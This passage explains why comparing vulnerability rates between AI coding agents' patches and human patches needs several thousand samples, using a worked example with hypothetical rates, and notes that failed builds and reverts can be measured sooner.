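A company can keep such records for its own code, but rare problems take a long time to measure. Suppose agents introduce five vulnerabilities per 1,000 merged patches and people introduce one. After 500 patches from each, the company should expect two or three vulnerabilities from agents and none or one from people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reliable comparison would need several thousand patches of similar difficulty and an equally careful search for flaws in both groups. Failed builds and reverted changes are more common, so a company could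 measure those much sooner.
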